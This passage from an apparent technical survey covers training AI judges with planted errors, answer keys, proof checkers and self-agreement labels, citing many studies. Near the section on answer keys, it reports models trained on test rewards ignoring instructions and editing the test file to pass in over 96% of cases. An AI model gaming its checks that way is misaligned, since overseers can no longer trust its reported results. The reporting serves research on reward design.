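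Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared planted errors with real complaints more directly. They took answers with a planted error and answers that users had complained about in real conversations, and had a model revise each answer twice, once with a description of the problem and once without. They kept the cases where only the revision with the description had fixed the problem, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. The table shows how often it chose the one that fixed the problem.

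| Model that wrote the revisions | Planted errors | Real complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 80.9% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6% | 34% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so guessing would score below 50%. A strong 2026 judge did far worse on real complaints than on planted errors, and it did worse when a stronger model had written the revisions. Part of the gap between real complaints and planted errors may come from the ground truth, because another AI judge had decided whether each revision fixed the problem. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, that second judge's decisions agreed with human checks at 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints. Some of the first judge's apparent mistakes on real complaints could therefore be correct choices.

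One possible fix is to plant errors that look more like real ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried this with small models on two simple tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. They first studied the errors that models made on each task, such as forgotten carries and single wrong digits in multiplication. They then planted similar errors in worked solutions and trained models to point out and correct them.

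For multiplication, the team collected 100 real errors from each of three models, and its generator of planted errors reproduced at least 95% of them exactly. But when a trained model continued a solution containing a real error, it often failed to notice. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognized 83% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones. Qwen 2.5 recognized 94% of planted errors and 8% of real ones in Sudoku, though its drop in multiplication was smaller, from 100% to 78%.

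This is probably because real errors depend on context. The generator puts a wrong digit in a random place, whereas a model tends to go wrong where similar models would also give the wrong digit a fairly high probability. These models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and they were looking for errors in a solution they were continuing rather than judging two finished answers. A large judge might apply what it learned to real errors more easily. Still, matching the kinds and frequencies of real errors may not be enough.

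Some evidence also favours planted errors. To train the bug-finding critics described earlier, McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. The contractors aimed for bugs that an existing critic would miss at least once in three attempts. Critics trained only on unmodified code did worse on both planted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made itself.

The team thinks this happened because contractors agreed more about which critique was better when they knew what the bug was. If so, an unrealistic planted error can still be useful, because a reliable label makes up for some loss of realism. The team says the planted bugs were quite different from natural ones. The method still required human work, since contractors planted the bugs and rated the critiques.

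### Preference leakage

A different problem is preference leakage, which *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines as a judge giving a model inflated scores because that model learned from data written by the judge or a related model. The trained model picks up habits of style and format that the judge likes.

To measure it, the team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of a small model, the "student", on each set of answers. Then they had the teachers judge the students against each other. For teachers A and B, the leakage score is

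½ × [(W_AA − M_A) / M_A + (W_BB − M_B) / M_B]

W_AA is the win rate of A's student when A is the judge, and M_A is that student's average win rate under the two judges. W_BB and M_B are defined the same way for B. Suppose A's student wins 60% of the time when A judges and 40% when B judges. Its average is 50%, so its win rate under A is a fifth higher than its average. If there are no ties, the win rate of B's student under B is also a fifth higher than its average, and the leakage score is 20%.

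With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, but almost exactly zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Results with a larger student, Qwen 2.5 14B, were similar. So leakage can be large, but it doesn't affect every pair of models. The team then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and their relatives:

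| Model that wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

The second row is the most worrying, because a developer may not know which models another developer's model learned from. The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time, so the answers contained recognisable traces of their teachers. When the team had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

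Li and colleagues trained chatbots, not judges, so their scores don't carry over directly to the Self-Taught Evaluator. Its answer pairs have some protection because Mixtral wrote both answers, so its style couldn't mark the winner. Leakage is more likely to come through the judgments. In the first round, Llama learned to imitate Mixtral's reasoning about which answer was better, and it may have picked up Mixtral's preferences too. Using the finished judge to compare a chatbot trained on Mixtral's answers with another chatbot would then resemble the case in the second row of the table. The effect might be smaller, since leakage fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers and the students learned from those choices with DPO.

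Related problems can affect the tests. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), RewardBench tends to favour reward models trained on preference data from GPT-4. Zeng and colleagues had earlier raised the concern that judges based on GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on the 47 LLMBar pairs whose worse answers GPT-4 wrote.

When the models' histories are known, the simplest precaution is to use unrelated models for writing the data and for judging. *CASTLE* also keeps the labels for training and evaluation separate, so that the test can reveal a fault in one source.

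Correcting the bias afterwards is harder. Li and colleagues tried several methods on comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. Before any correction, GPT-4's rate of wrongly preferring its student was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly preferring the other model. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step reduced this gap to 15.6 points, and paraphrasing the answers didn't reduce it. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of comparisons worked best, reducing the gap to 7.3 points, but the team needed the human verdicts to measure the bias and check the adjustment.

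## Training judges on questions with checkable answers

When questions have known solutions, a developer can collect realistic errors instead of planting them. As in the shelf-life experiment, a program grades a model's answers and the developer pairs a right answer with a wrong one, so the error is one the model really made.

One question can supply many pairs. If a model answers it 20 times and is right eight times, matching each right answer with each wrong one gives 8 × 12 = 96 pairs, although a judge learns less from these than from 96 pairs drawn from different questions.

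The label also lets a program mark the judge's verdict right or wrong, provided the judge gives it without seeing the solution. Developers already use such marks as rewards when they train models to solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, and they can train judges the same way. The method also works with constructed pairs.

### How J1 learns from its verdicts

Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 on EvalPlanner's 22,000 pairs. About 17,000 are WildChat pairs made with altered prompts, as for the Self-Taught Evaluator. The other 5,000 use competition problems from the MATH dataset, with a model's failed attempts as the worse answers.

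EvalPlanner learned by DPO, in two rounds, from judgments collected before each round. J1 writes new judgments throughout its training, with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):

1. The judge reads a pair and writes five judgments, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program gives each judgment a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program works out how each judgment did relative to its group: A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
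4. Training makes the words of a judgment more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative, with a limit on how much one step can change.
5. The updated judge writes judgments of the next pairs.

Suppose three of the five verdicts are right. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so A is +0.82 for each right verdict and −1.22 for each wrong one. If only one verdict is right, its A is +2.0 and the others' is −0.5, so a rare success on a hard pair has a large effect. If all five are right or all five are wrong, every A is zero (the program skips the division) and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

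The reward depends only on the verdict, and no teacher model shows the judge how to reason. During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the answers it was comparing. Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalising wrong verdicts and rewarding correct formatting, but neither consistently improved results.

J1's training used no human-labelled pairs, but human judgments still had some influence, because the team chose which version of the judge to keep by its accuracy on RewardBench, whose labels people had verified. This choice also makes J1's RewardBench score a little less trustworthy than its scores on other tests.

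### Rewarding the right verdict in both orders

To reduce position bias, the team put both orders of each pair of answers in the same training batch. It could then use a stricter reward, which is 1 only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

A judge that is right 80% of the time when the better answer comes first and 40% when it comes second would earn 0.6 on average under the ordinary reward, the same as a judge that is right 60% of the time in either order. Under the stricter reward, if the verdicts are independent, the first judge would earn 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the second 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The stricter reward therefore favours the judge that depends less on position.

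The version of J1 that scores one answer at a time was trained on the same pairs, so nobody had to supply target scores. The judge scores the two answers in each pair separately and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. Such a judge can't have a position bias, but it can give both answers the same score.

The table shows results, in percentages, for judges based on Llama 3.1 8B. The first and last columns of figures give consistent accuracy, and the middle one gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order of the answers or the two scores tied. PPE Correctness is a set of right and wrong answers to checkable questions.

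| Judge | PPE Correctness | Reversed or tied, PPE Correctness | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before judge training | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 |
| One order per pair | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| Both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 |
| Both orders, stricter reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 |
| Single-answer scores | 53.8 | 9.4 | 57.7 |

Showing the judge both orders made little difference on PPE Correctness. The stricter reward helped more, although the judge still reversed itself on more than a quarter of the pairs. Much of the single-answer judge's large lead comes from the measure used. It is more consistent than the pairwise judge but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If each tie counts as half a success, it scores 58.5% on PPE Correctness, while the pairwise judge trained on both orders averages 58.8% over the two orders.

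Tied scores can also be a problem for the single-answer judge. The 70B version scored 65.0% on PPE Correctness when it scored each answer once and 74.8% when it averaged 32 scores per answer, which takes 32 times as much computing.

### Better at correctness, hardly better at preferences

The main 70B judge compares pairs of responses and was trained on both orders of each pair with the ordinary reward. The table compares it with its starting model, Llama 3.3 70B, and with EvalPlanner, which used the same starting model and the same pairs. PPE Preference consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena. All figures are percentages, and those for JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval are consistent accuracy.

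| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | EvalPlanner | J1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 48.6 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 52.2 | 65.4 | 69.3 |
| RM-Bench | 69.5 | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| RewardBench | 85.4 | 93.8 | 93.3 |
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 65.6 | 66.3 |

J1 gained 11.4 points on JudgeBench, or 40 of the benchmark's 350 pairs, and 7.2 points on PPE Correctness. EvalPlanner made about two thirds of each gain, so the training pairs seem to matter more than the switch to GRPO. With the 8B model, the switch mattered more. EvalPlanner scored 30.2% on JudgeBench, slightly below its starting model, while J1 scored 42.0%.

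J1 improved most on the MATH problems in PPE Correctness, by 12.9 points, which is unsurprising because MATH also supplied training problems. But it also gained between 4.7 and 6.9 points on each of the other four subjects, including programming, so what it learned carried over to other questions with right answers.

It gained 0.4 points on human preferences. The test has 10,200 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about half a point, and the gain could easily be due to chance.

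The simplest explanation is that the training pairs contained no information about people's tastes. The MATH pairs teach a judge to prefer correct answers, and the WildChat pairs teach it to prefer answers to the question the user actually asked. Neither teaches it how visitors to Chatbot Arena choose between two correct and relevant answers, which may depend on which one is friendlier or better organised. Skill at predicting human preferences can also differ widely from skill at identifying correct answers. GPT-4o scored 67.1% on PPE Preference, slightly above J1, but 57.6% on PPE Correctness, 15 points below J1.

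One reason for caution is that the 8B judge did improve on human preferences, from 56.4% to 60.3%, almost as much as it improved on PPE Correctness. A weak judge may gain from any training that makes it read both answers carefully, while a 70B model can already do that. Another reason is that the votes are noisy, since only one visitor judges each pair, so the best possible score may not be far above 66%. There is still some room to improve, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.0% and one reward model scored 68.3%.

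The results only partly support Whitehouse and colleagues' claim that J1 does better than DeepSeek-R1 on tasks without checkable answers. J1 leads by 6.5 points in RewardBench's Chat Hard category and by 5.5 in its safety category. But Chat Hard contains many pairs that resemble J1's WildChat pairs, and DeepSeek-R1 is ahead on human votes.

Human labels alone might not have solved the problem. In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between choosing the criteria that matter and applying them rigorously, both of which a judge must do. For a mathematics problem the criterion is obvious, so rewarding correct verdicts mostly teaches the judge to apply it more rigorously. For a chat answer, a judge may reach the wrong verdict by reasoning carefully about the wrong criterion, and the reward doesn't show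 whether the choice of criterion or the reasoning was at fault.

Their alternative uses the short reasons that annotators write beside their preferences. A copy of the model that is given the reason acts as teacher to a copy that isn't. At each word of the student's judgment, training moves the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's. In one example, an annotator had noted that an explanation "correctly includes" something. The teacher then gave "Correctness" a 97% probability as the next criterion, while the student's probability was spread across several criteria.

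Judges trained this way beat judges trained only on verdicts by 2 to 9 points on subjective categories and did about as well on objective ones. The verdict-only judges had also learned from human preferences, so the form of the reward was part of the problem. However, this training requires more work from annotators, who must explain their choices as well as make them.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that judge training specify which attributes take priority and how to settle conflicts between them. An answer key can't provide these rules for open-ended chat, so someone has to decide how much each criterion counts.

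Developers who run out of checkable questions may turn to another model for labels. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge of general helpfulness in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. Two models wrote the answers and a third chose the better one, producing 98,327 labelled pairs. The team compared the judge with labels from models but not with the preferences of people who speak those languages, so the judge could have learned the third model's preferences without anyone noticing.

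### Judges that run code

A program can easily do some checks that are hard for a language model. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, TIR-Judge, to write and run Python while it grades (*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*).

One test prompt was to write a letter to a friend entirely in capitals, using the letter O at least 40 times. TIR-Judge wrote a few lines of code to check the two answers. The first had 58 Os and no lower-case letters, while the second had 60 Os but broke the rule about capitals, so TIR-Judge chose the first. Qwen3 8B, the model TIR-Judge started from, counted by reading and got 23 and 20, then chose the second answer on the grounds that it contained more Os.

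Xu and colleagues trained the judge on about 26,000 examples, some of which still depended on people. They took pairs they describe as human-labelled from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and Safe-RLHF for safety. They made other pairs by having several open models answer questions with known solutions, or follow instructions that a program could check, and then matching successful responses with failed ones.

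The reward for a judgment is

R = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × T)

C is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. T is 1 only if the judgment has the required format, its code runs without errors, and the judge runs code no more than three times. A right verdict with broken code therefore gets a reward of 0.1, and a wrong verdict gets 0 however good the code is. On safety and general helpfulness prompts, the judge gets full reward only if it doesn't use code.

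The table gives accuracy in percent on PPE Correctness for the 8B judge, comparing two answers at a time.

| Part of the test | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 8B with code, untrained | TIR-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 |
| Mathematics | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 |
| Programming | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 |
| General knowledge | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 |
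| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 |

Letting the untrained model run code barely helped on average, so the judge had to learn when and how to do it. After training, the gains were large on questions a program can check and small on those that require knowing a fact. This version of TIR-Judge alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating its own successful judgments, without learning from a stronger model's. It beat a version that had first imitated Gemini 2.5 Flash, which averaged 73.0%.

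Some of these gains came from the training rather than the code. When Xu and colleagues repeated the training without code, the text-only judge did worse than the one with code on reasoning and instructions but slightly better on chat and safety. This matches the contrast in J1's results, since better checking doesn't help much with answers that have nothing definite to check.

Xu and colleagues also used TIR-Judge to pick the best of several answers to competition mathematics and hard programming problems. Its choices were 3.9 to 6.7 points more accurate than those of RRM, a judge that reasons only in text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't accurately reflect its value in training another model, so this kind of practical trial is useful.

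### Judges that look things up

Running code doesn't help a judge decide whether a long medical report is accurate. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical abstracts before choosing between two long answers.

They made 27,000 training pairs without human labels. A model read a document and wrote a question about it. A model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once from memory. The answer written with the document was treated as the better one. Strictly speaking, these are constructed pairs, because no program checks whether either answer is right. But the training method is the same as J1's, with a reward for choosing the intended winner and an extra reward for using the appropriate search tool.

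The judge gets the extra reward for searching only if its verdict is also right. When the team removed this reward, the judge stopped searching and guessed from its existing knowledge. When the team rewarded searching even if the verdict was wrong, the judge searched far too much.

OpenReward chose the intended winner 91.3% of the time across three test sets made the same way. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 63.2% with search tools. RM-R1, a judge that can't search, reached 68.0% after further training on the same pairs, which suggests searching accounts for much of the difference.

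The medical results cast some doubt on the labels. Without tools, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the intended winner only 33% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. They may have preferred fluent but unsupported answers. But some answers written from memory may actually have been better, for instance if the document led the other answer to cover only part of the subject. In that case, part of OpenReward's 91.3% would come from learning to recognise which answer was written using a document.

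On two tests from other sources, PandaLM and RewardBench, it averaged 78.5%, about the same as RRM's 78.1%, although RRM had trained on 420,000 pairs. That is respectable for a judge with 7 billion parameters, but nearly 13 points lower than its result on the home-made tests.

### Using answer keys to filter a teacher's judgments

Developers can also use known answers without reinforcement learning on fresh judgments. For *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, write judgments and kept those with the right verdict. For part of the data, the model judged answers to benchmark questions, and a program compared its verdicts with the answer key. Much of the rest came from public collections of preference pairs and judgments, where the team relied on existing labels, including human ones. Of the four judges described here, only J1 and OpenReward were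 trained without human-labelled pairs.

The smaller CompassJudger-2, with 7 billion parameters, learned to imitate the selected judgments. An additional term in the training loss raised the probability of the right verdict relative to the wrong one. Training raised the model's JudgeBench score from 23.2% to 63.1%. Without the additional term it reached 61.8%, so nearly all the improvement came from imitating the selected judgments. The 32-billion-parameter version gained much less, from 59.8% to 65.5%.

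The 7B judge's gain may be partly due to having seen some of the test questions in training. Its training data included model answers to a benchmark that the paper calls MMLU but cites as MMLU-Pro, and JudgeBench takes some questions from MMLU-Pro. Singh and colleagues found that judges could be up to ten points more accurate on questions they had seen in training, even when the answers were new. The larger judge's modest gain suggests that any such advantage is limited.

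### What an answer key misses

Suppose one answer simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. Another uses a valid method, dividing the top and bottom by 16, but mistakenly writes 1/3 at the end. The first answer is better according to the answer key. A judge that picks the second because the first used a nonsensical method gets no reward, so training pushes it towards accepting such methods.

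Models often get multiple-choice questions right by luck. If a model knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it gets 55% right, and more than a quarter of its right answers are lucky guesses. The labels for those guesses are correct about the final answer, but they are misleading examples for a judge learning to assess reasoning.

Rewarding a judge for correct verdicts often rewards bad reasoning too, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. A model that guesses the answer to an open-ended mathematics problem is almost never right. Over many pairs, the lucky and unlucky guesses should roughly cancel out, unless the bad reasoning tends to lead to the right verdict. It helps to require the right verdict with the answers shown in both orders, because a judge that guesses each time then succeeds only a quarter of the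 time.

A program that fails a sound test is wrong, but one that passes may still contain a bug. If a bug affects 2% of inputs and the developer runs 34 random tests, the program has about a 50% chance of passing them all. Well-chosen tests catch more bugs because they include unusual inputs. When a passing program is paired with a failing one, a hidden bug in the passing program will seldom reverse the label, but the judge may learn to treat a faulty program as a good answer.

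Tests also don't measure some qualities that programmers care about. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix bugs in programs from coding competitions. A model rewarded only for passing the tests learned to rewrite programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The rewrites worked, but a programmer would have had to reread the whole program.

The team's solution was to add examples of how people fix bugs. A second model, the discriminator, learned to tell human fixes from the first model's fixes. The reward became

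R = (1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0) × (the discriminator's probability that a person wrote the fix)

The share of bugs fixed rose from 50% to 65%, about as high as with tests alone, and the changes were nearly as small as those people make. Because the two parts are multiplied, a natural-looking fix scores zero if it fails the tests.

This experiment trained a model to fix programs, but it is also relevant to training judges. An answer key can't rank two fixes that both pass every test, so a judge trained only on pairs ranked by the key never learns to prefer the smaller change. The discriminator learned something close to that preference without human verdicts, because its labels recorded only who had written each fix. It needed 22,000 human-written fixes, but programmers had already produced them for other reasons. Human authorship is also an imperfect sign of quality, so the tests had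 to remain part of the reward.

The model being trained must also be unable to alter the checker. In another of the team's experiments, a model had to solve arithmetic puzzles and return its solution along with the file that tested it. When rewarded only for passing, it learned to change the test file, and did so in more than 96% of cases even with training designed to keep it close to its earlier behaviour. Adding the discriminator cut this to 1%. The examples in this experiment came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than from people, and a tenth of them also cheated. A developer who trained a judge on "right" answers from a test that a model could edit would be teaching the judge to approve cheating.

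### Proof checkers

A proof checker can grade a proof, which an answer key can't do because the final line is the given statement. The checker takes a statement and proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. An accepted proof and a rejected one for the same statement make a labeled pair, and flawed reasoning can't be labeled correct just because it happens to reach the right answer.

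Until recently, few long proofs existed in this form because translating them took people years. In October 2026, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days.

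The work found mistakes that expert readers had missed. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing assumptions, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and proved it by another route. Because the theorem was true, checking only the conclusion would have missed the problem, just as an answer key misses faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer.

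The by-products of the project's proof could help to train or test a judge. Axiom plans to release the list of errors. A developer could pair each faulty passage with its correction and ask a judge which is sound. These would be real, subtle errors by experts, and the checker would confirm that the corrected version works. There are too few serious errors to train a judge, but they could make a demanding test. For training, a developer could use the many failed attempts that AI agents make while working towards a proof.

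A judge would still be useful alongside a formal proof checker, because most mathematicians write in ordinary language. The checker could supply labels for proofs written both formally and in ordinary language, and the judge could learn from them to grade proofs written only in ordinary language. How well this would work is an open question, because a formal proof spells out steps that an ordinary-language proof leaves to the reader.

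This method is becoming usable in more areas of mathematics. A proof checker can handle a question only if someone has defined the question's terms in the checker's formal language. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, published in November, describes a translation of a reference work on modern algebraic geometry that runs to about 7,500 pages. AI agents can import the translated definitions and theorems into new proofs, so developers can pose questions in that field without first having to formalize its foundations.

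These labels are imperfect because the kernel may reject a good idea over a small coding error, so a rejected proof isn't always worse in the sense a mathematician would care about. The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof is clear or illuminating, and 43.1 million lines are too many for people to review.

More seriously, the kernel checks the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant. If someone accidentally gives a theorem two assumptions that can't both be true, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a Tsinghua University team working on the same classification theorem had produced more than 994,000 lines of formal mathematics by August. One of the team's main difficulties was telling whether the formal version was faithful to the original text. When its system meets something doubtful, it stops and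 asks a person to decide.

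## Using a model's own agreement as the label

Many questions have a right answer that nobody has written down. For example, a photograph of a car park shows a definite number of red cars, but if no one has counted them, there is nothing to compare a model's count with. A developer can still ask the model the same question many times and treat its most common answer, called an agreement label, as correct.

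Developers can get labels from a model's agreement with itself in two ways. They can sample several answers to the same question and label the most common one as better than a rarer one. Or they can have a judge compare the same two answers several times and use its most common verdict as the label. Both methods need only computation to produce new labels.

### When voting helps

Suppose a judge has the same chance p of being right each time it reads a particular pair, and one verdict doesn't affect the next. If it gives an odd number N of verdicts, the chance that most of them are right is

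P(majority right) = Σ C(N, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k verdicts out of N. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches 1 as N grows if p is above 0.5. If p is below 0.5, it approaches 0.

| Number of verdicts | Majority right if p = 60% | Majority right if p = 40% |
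|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting makes a judge more reliable on pairs it usually gets right and less reliable on pairs it usually gets wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many pairs of each kind there are. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time on 70% of the pairs, and 25% of the time on the other 30%. Its overall accuracy is 60%. With 15 votes per pair, about 69% of the labels are right, and adding more votes can't raise that above 70%. Nearly every label on the other 30% is wrong, because the judge usually repeats the same mistake when it rereads a pair. Discarding close votes won't remove these bad labels, because the votes on those pairs are just as lopsided as on the rest.

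Voting on answers can work even when the model is usually wrong. If the right number comes up 30% of the time and no wrong number comes up more than 10%, the most common answer will usually be right. Voting on which of two responses is better doesn't have this advantage, because all the wrong votes go to the same response.

### A judge of answers about images

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* combines agreement labels with planted errors. A team at Meta and the University of Washington trained Llama 3.2 11B, a model that reads both images and text, on 100,000 prompts with pictures. Each of the four rounds had three steps:

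1. The model made pairs. It answered each question with a short, definite answer 16 times, and the team kept the question if at least five answers matched. The most common answer became the better one, and a different answer, drawn at random, became the worse one. For captions and long answers, the model planted errors in one version, in the spirit of Meta's earlier text-only method.
2. The current judge compared the two answers in both orders. The team kept a pair only if the judge chose the intended winner each time.
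3. The judge trained on the reasoning and verdicts that had passed this filter.

In one planted error, a downtown of glass skyscrapers 40 to 50 storeys high became a quiet suburb of brick colonial buildings.

Five matching answers out of 16 is a weak requirement for multiple-choice questions. With four options, a model that guesses at random will meet it more than 98% of the time, because it fails only if it chooses each option exactly four times. The requirement should remove more bad labels when the answer is a number, since random errors rarely produce the same number.

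The table shows the judge's accuracy on two sets of human-checked and other reference labels. The last column covers the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench.

| Round | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.383 | 0.499 | 0.317 |
| 1 | 0.452 | 0.519 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.304 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.538 | 0.307 |
| 4 | 0.538 | 0.539 | 0.329 |

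The judge's final score on VL-RewardBench, 0.51 according to the paper's abstract, is level with Llama 3.2 90B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet but below GPT-4o's 0.624. The judge started below chance on this test, so part of the gain may come from correcting a systematic error. On Multimodal RewardBench, all three larger models scored well above the small judge. About three fifths of its gain there came from short questions about pictures, on which its score rose from 0.565 to 0.689.

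Safety scores hardly changed. The team attributes this to its training pairs, because it never asked the model to produce toxic or biased answers. The team also stopped training when scores on these two benchmarks levelled off, so reference labels influenced the result somewhat even though the training data contained none.

Surprisingly, the judge trained on majority labels did better than one trained on pairs in which the better answer matched the known solution. It led by an average of 8.6% on VL-RewardBench's reasoning questions and 9.5% on the short questions about pictures.

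Much of this advantage came from having more data, because more of the majority-labelled pairs passed the both-orders filter. This was probably because the same model had produced the answers and the verdicts and tended to agree with itself. When the team cut the majority-labelled set to the size of the answer-key set, the advantage shrank but didn't disappear. To explain this, the team suggests that a correct label doesn't guarantee sound reasoning, and gives an example of a judgment that focused on style and missed a transcription error. But judgments of majority-labelled pairs can have the same fault, so this doesn't explain the advantage. Another possible explanation is that an answer key lets in questions the model rarely gets right, and its reasoning on those is poor even when its verdict is correct.

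The result is encouraging for developers without answer keys, but it comes from one small model. The filter also offers little protection against shared errors. If the model misreads a picture the same way nearly every time, it will probably make the same mistake when it judges the pair.

### Learning from majority verdicts

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) applies voting to the verdicts of text judges. The judge gives eight verdicts on each pair of answers, each scored −1 if it favours the first answer and +1 if it favours the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it gave the same pair earlier in training, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. For example, if five verdicts favour the first answer and three favour the second, the current average is −0.25. If the earlier labels average +0.5, the sum is +0.25, so the second answer is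 still labelled as better. Each verdict that matches the label earns a reward, plus a small bonus if its written reasoning resembles that of the other judgments.

The table gives average scores across five tests. Every trained judge in it learned by reinforcement learning.

| Source of labels | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| People (HelpSteer3) | 69.8 | 72.5 |
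| Plain majority vote | 69.5 | 71.7 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

Plain voting produced half to three quarters of the gain from human labels, and ConsistRM produced a larger gain than human labels did. The earlier labels seem essential. Without them, the 8B judge scored 70.4, slightly worse than with no training. Although plain voting raised the average score, it lowered the 8B judge's score on one of the five tests from 78.8 to 74.2. Liang and colleagues attribute this drop to labels that became more biased late in training.

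The method still used human labels to select its training data. The team removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label but kept pairs on which all eight were wrong, so voting was less accurate on the remaining data than it would be on an ordinary sample. A developer without human labels couldn't apply this filter and might get better or worse results.

### A model that judges its own judgments

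Voting gives every judgment equal weight. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, instead had a model decide which of its own judgments were better. This extends Self-Rewarding, in which a model writes answers, scores them and trains on the scores. Self-Rewarding trains the model to answer but not to judge, and the team thought this was why its gains soon level off.

The researchers started from Llama 3 8B and ran four rounds with 5,000 prompts each. The model wrote seven answers to each prompt and scored each one out of five, 11 times. The average scores determined which answers became preference pairs, with a rule favouring shorter answers when scores were close. To train the model's judging, the researchers took the answer whose scores varied most. Acting as a "meta-judge", the model compared its own judgments of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The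 judgments that did best and worst in these comparisons formed another preference pair, and the researchers trained the model on both kinds of pair with DPO.

On AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-Rewarding with the same length rule reached 35.5%. On the harder questions of Arena-Hard, the score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for Self-Rewarding. Part of the gain came from human rankings of answers, which the team used to train the model before the first round. That training alone raised the two scores to 25.5% and 24.2%.

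There is much less evidence that the model became a better judge. Its agreement with GPT-4's labels on 170 pairs rose from 56.0% to 57.4%, a difference of two or three pairs. Its agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement didn't last.

Adding a meta-judge to assess the model's judgments delayed saturation, but the meta-judge soon developed biases too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that it chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first 48% of the time before that round and 88% after. The judge's average score also climbed from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of five, which left little room to distinguish a good answer from a very good one. The team stopped training the model to judge after two rounds and trained it only to answer in the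 last two.

### Grading proofs by repeated checking

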